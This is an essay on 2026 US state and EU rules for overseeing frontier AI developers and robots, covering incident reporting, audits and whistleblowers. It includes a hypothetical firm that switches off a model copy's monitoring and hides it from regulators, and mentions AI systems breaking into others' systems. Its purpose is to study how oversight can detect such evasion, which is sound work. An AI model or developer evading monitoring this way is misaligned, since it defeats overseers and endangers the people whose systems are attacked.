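"Catastrophic risk" means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Nobody has reported harm close to this scale from the break-ins of 2026, so a developer could argue that it had to report them only if they fell into the last category. Even if a developer had reported them to the state, the victims might not have found out. SB 53 doesn't require developers to tell an organisation that their models have broken into the organisation's systems, though other laws may.

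The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. A single penalty would not deter a developer that stood to gain $5 million by skipping a safety review, even if the state caught every violation. Repeated violations could cost more, and the attorney general can use other laws too, but the EU can fine a company with a turnover of €10 billion up to €300 million.

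SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with the federal government. If such a contract required secrecy about an altered model, the developer might not have to report it to California. This would closely resemble the arrangement at Hyper Base, where the government was the customer and wanted both the alteration and the secrecy.

### New York and Illinois

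The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same thresholds and definition of "deploy" as California's law. Developers must send their summaries of internal risks to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services every three months, unless the office agrees to a different schedule.

Developers must report an incident within 72 hours instead of 15 days. The 72 hours also start once the developer has learned enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, which makes it harder to delay a report by putting off a conclusion. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

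New York's RAISE Act requires large developers to file a disclosure statement that names their owners and contacts, but the statement doesn't have to list their models. The office can write further reporting rules, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), so it might ask for such a list later.

Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* argues that the three state laws reach any developer whose models are accessible to users in those states, which includes effectively every major developer. Whether the laws reach internal models is less certain. New York's act applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, so it might not cover an unreleased model that a company keeps entirely in Texas.

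Unlike California and New York, Illinois requires independent audits, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law on 7 July 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). From 1 January 2028, each large developer must hire an auditor every year to check that it complies. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) suggests that the law may mark a shift from disclosure towards verification. The maximum penalties match New York's.

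The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a Senate version of the bill, describes the audit in detail, though the signed act may differ in places. The auditor gets all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted copies of whatever the developer has published. The developer may require the auditor to read these materials on its premises and may restrict note-taking, but it may not make the auditor's fee depend on the result.

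The developer still chooses and pays the auditor, who may hope to be hired again next year. Illinois has not adopted the central fund or random assignment from Gujarat's reforms. The state also sees less than the auditor does, because under the signed act the developer sends the state a summary and a redacted report, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

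### Who may call themselves an AI auditor

A California law signed on 9 September 2026, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until January 2028 to work out how to designate "independent verification organizations" with expertise in AI risks, but it expressly doesn't require any developer to hire one. Senator Jerry McNerney's office describes the scheme as voluntary but also says that it establishes independent evaluations of AI. It would be more accurate to say that it establishes a list of possible evaluators. Developers have some reason to use them, because an audit under the identified standards counts as relevant but not conclusive evidence if somebody later sues over harm.

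A companion law, which CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) summarises, creates a public register of AI auditors by January 2029, after which only registered auditors may carry out covered AI audits. Members of the public can report misconduct, and the agency can investigate and remove auditors from the register. An earlier draft would have barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit. The final version forbids them to seek or accept one during the audit. An auditor who hopes to work for a client after the audit could therefore still have a reason to please it, unless the law's general ban on conflicts of interest covers this.

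Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told MLex (2026) that these laws lay the groundwork for later audit requirements. She expects 2027 to be "the year of the AI audit". That seems early, because the Illinois audits start in 2028.

At the federal level, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press reported that the companies agreed to police themselves through internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord has no legal force, so authorities can't use it to demand access or fine a company that stops complying. It could still be useful to insiders, who can compare what they see at work with a definite public promise.

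### Robots and "substantial modification"

The law for physical machines is older and in some ways stricter. From 20 January 2027, the EU's Machinery Regulation 2023/1230 replaces a directive from 2006. It covers companies that build robots for use in their own factories as well as those that sell robots.

Anyone who makes a "substantial modification" to a robot takes on a manufacturer's duties for the part that the change affects, including a new assessment of its safety. A change counts as substantial if it meets all of these conditions:

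1. Somebody makes it, physically or digitally, after the machine has gone on the market or into use.
2. The manufacturer did not foresee or plan it.
3. It creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk.
4. The machine then needs either new guards or protective devices that require changes to its safety controls, or further measures to keep it stable or strong enough.

A warehouse manager who rewrites a robot's software so that it ignores people in its path may well become its manufacturer in law. If he only selects a faster mode that the original manufacturer provided, he hasn't substantially modified the robot, because the manufacturer planned for that change, though he may still be breaking workplace-safety law. A manufacturer could therefore keep some risky changes from counting as substantial modifications by planning for them, but it would then have to cover them in its own safety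 assessment.

The regulation's most useful provision for an inspector requires machines to collect evidence of interventions in their software, legitimate or not. A log of these interventions and of new versions of the safety software must remain available for five years, and a national authority can ask for it. The log would help an inspector identify a manager who raises a machine's speed limit for Christmas and restores it in January. EU product law also lets national authorities inspect without notice, and each country sets its own penalties.

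The main rules compare as follows:

| Rules | Whom they cover | Does internal use count? | Incident reports | Who can inspect or test? | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models; strictest above 10²⁵ operations | Often not, if purely internal | Without undue delay | The Commission, or experts it appoints | 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| California SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations; mostly those with revenue above $500 million | Yes, in frameworks and risk summaries | 15 days; 24 hours if life is at risk | The law creates no inspectors | $1 million per violation |
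| New York RAISE Act | As in California | As in California | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is at risk | No express testing power | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315 | As in California | As in California | 72 hours in the Senate version | A private auditor, from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million |
| White House accord | Six companies | Unclear | Unclear | An external auditor | None |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Makers of machines, and those who substantially modify them | Yes | Makers must report risks they find | National authorities, also without notice | Set by each country |

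### A hidden model in California and Illinois

Suppose a developer called Larch has revenue of $2 billion, offices in California and customers in Illinois. It tests a model thoroughly and releases it. Its engineers then make a copy that refuses less, and they switch off the copy's monitoring program because the program keeps interrupting overnight jobs. Larch uses the copy internally to write software and run experiments. Its reports to the authorities describe only the released model.

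In California, Larch doesn't have to publish a report on the copy, because no third party can use it. Larch's framework requires a safety review before extensive internal use, so skipping the review breaks the law, but nobody outside the company can see that Larch skipped it. The quarterly summary Larch sends to the Office of Emergency Services is probably unlawful too, since Larch may not mislead anyone about how it manages catastrophic risk, but an official who reads it will see only an accurate account of a well-tested model.

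California authorities are most likely to learn of the copy from a person, such as a member of Larch's safety team who reports it to the attorney general. The attorney general could then demand documents, as he did when he investigated OpenAI. Without such a report, authorities might learn of the copy only after it had attacked someone else's systems and the victim had traced the attack to Larch.

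In Illinois, an auditor also visits once a year from 2028. She reads the framework, asks for records of the safety reviews and compares them with Larch's list of internal models. If the copy is on the list, she will see that its review is missing. If Larch has left it off, she has to look for it in records that Larch didn't prepare for her, such as server logs or bills for computing time. Whether she can insist on seeing these depends on how "reasonably necessary" is interpreted. The Senate version gives her access to materials but doesn't mention running tests on the models.

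Even fairly good annual audits could take a long time to find the copy. Suppose that each audit has a 50% chance of finding it and that Larch starts using the copy at a random point in the year. The first audit comes after six months on average, and it takes two audits on average to find the copy, so the expected delay is 18 months. Larch then has 30 days to publish the redacted report. This estimate assumes that the audits are independent, but an auditor who works from the same incomplete list each year could miss the copy every time.

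### Should inspectors arrive unannounced?

Larch's auditor would do better if she came unannounced. With notice, a software company could probably redirect its internal work to an approved model at least as fast as factory workers can restore a bypassed guard. Mandatory access would also help, because a company with something to hide will tend to refuse access if it can.

Developers have reasonable objections, and the most serious is probably the need for secrecy. An unreleased model can be worth billions of dollars, and every additional outsider with access might leak or steal it. The California Legislature shared part of this concern and kept reports on internal use confidential because it thought publishing them could threaten public safety. Illinois compromises by letting the auditor see the material under the developer's security rules. But if those rules forbid taking notes, the auditor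 will find it hard to compare this year's records with last year's.

Regulators may also lack the expertise to use their access. California sends its reports to an emergency-services office and New York to a financial regulator, and neither has a long history of examining AI models. They can hire specialists, and New York will charge large developers to cover the running costs of its new office. But they will compete for staff with the companies they oversee. Inspectors without expertise would learn little from a surprise visit to a data centre, because servers look the same whichever model they run.

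The same worry applies to private auditors. At a hearing on AB 1405 reported by Citizen Portal, Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce called the registry "premature", saying AI auditing has no objective standards for judging auditors. Rob Ellerveld of the Transparency Coalition, who supported the bill, said businesses wouldn't work without audited financial statements. Bennett has a point, given how often the investigators in *AuditBench* missed a planted fault. But her objection applies mainly to hard questions about a model's behaviour. An auditor doesn't need a mature science of AI to check whether Larch reviewed every model it uses.

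When overseers inspect software, surprise probably matters more than being there in person. A developer could keep a secure log of which model handles each piece of internal work, and an overseer could ask for extracts on random dates. This would cost less than a raid and expose fewer secrets. The Machinery Regulation requires a similar log for changes to a robot's safety software, but the US state laws don't expressly require one for internal AI models. The overseer would also need a way to check that the developer had not altered the log.

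### Whistleblowers

An insider can reveal things that none of these inspections would, such as a model that is on no list and why someone left it off. SB 53 forbids developers from punishing certain employees who report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law. If an employee shows that reporting contributed to her dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. Wilson Sonsini notes that employees can bring these cases themselves, but only the attorney general can seek the law's civil penalties. Devin Kim says that xAI dismissed him in September 2025, which was before these protections took effect.

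SB 53's whistleblower protection covers only employees who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical incidents. At Larch, the engineers who switched off the monitor might not qualify, and neither might a colleague who noticed what they had done. California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees who report violations. SB 53 covers reports to the attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but not to journalists. The EU's whistleblower directive, which applies to breaches of the AI Act, protects public disclosure in some circumstances, such as when an earlier report to the authorities has led to no action.

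New York's act has no whistleblower provisions. California's SB 53 already requires an anonymous internal channel, with monthly updates to the employee and quarterly summaries for directors. Davis Wright Tremaine lists these same requirements as ways Illinois goes beyond California, so the improvement looks small. An internal channel would do little at Larch if the people reading the reports had approved the copy.

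### Evaluators inside the company

An outside evaluator who works inside a company for months can see how it normally operates as well as what it prepares for an audit. Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to such evaluators in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Sam Altman pledged the same for OpenAI.

At Larch, an embedded evaluator might hear an engineer complain about the monitor or notice that jobs no longer stop overnight. She wouldn't need to know in advance what to look for, which is a big advantage over an auditor with a checklist. But unless a law prevents it, the company can decide which teams she meets, what she may publish and when she has to leave. Wijk and colleagues worked under such limits during their six days at OpenAI, and their findings still embarrassed the company.

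An evaluator may also become less independent after a year among people who consider a missing monitor normal. Rotating the evaluators would help, as would giving them the right to contact the regulator without the company's permission.

### Incident reports and outside measurements

Incident reports reveal failures that a developer has noticed and recognised as reportable. They are useful for learning how machines go wrong, and a false report can lead to prosecution, as it did for Cruise. But they are a poor way to find altered machines that do what their operators want. If Larch's copy works well for two years, Larch will not have to disclose it under incident-reporting rules during that time.

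Independent measurement, like the road tests of Volkswagen's cars, doesn't depend on the operator's honesty. An inspector could stand in a warehouse and time a robot to check whether it keeps to its speed limit. An authority could also buy a robot from its maker and test it, though this wouldn't reveal whether a manager had switched off the limit in one building.

Anyone can test a public chatbot in much the same way, but Larch's copy has no public users. Outsiders could measure only its effects on systems beyond the company, and by then it would have left Larch's control.
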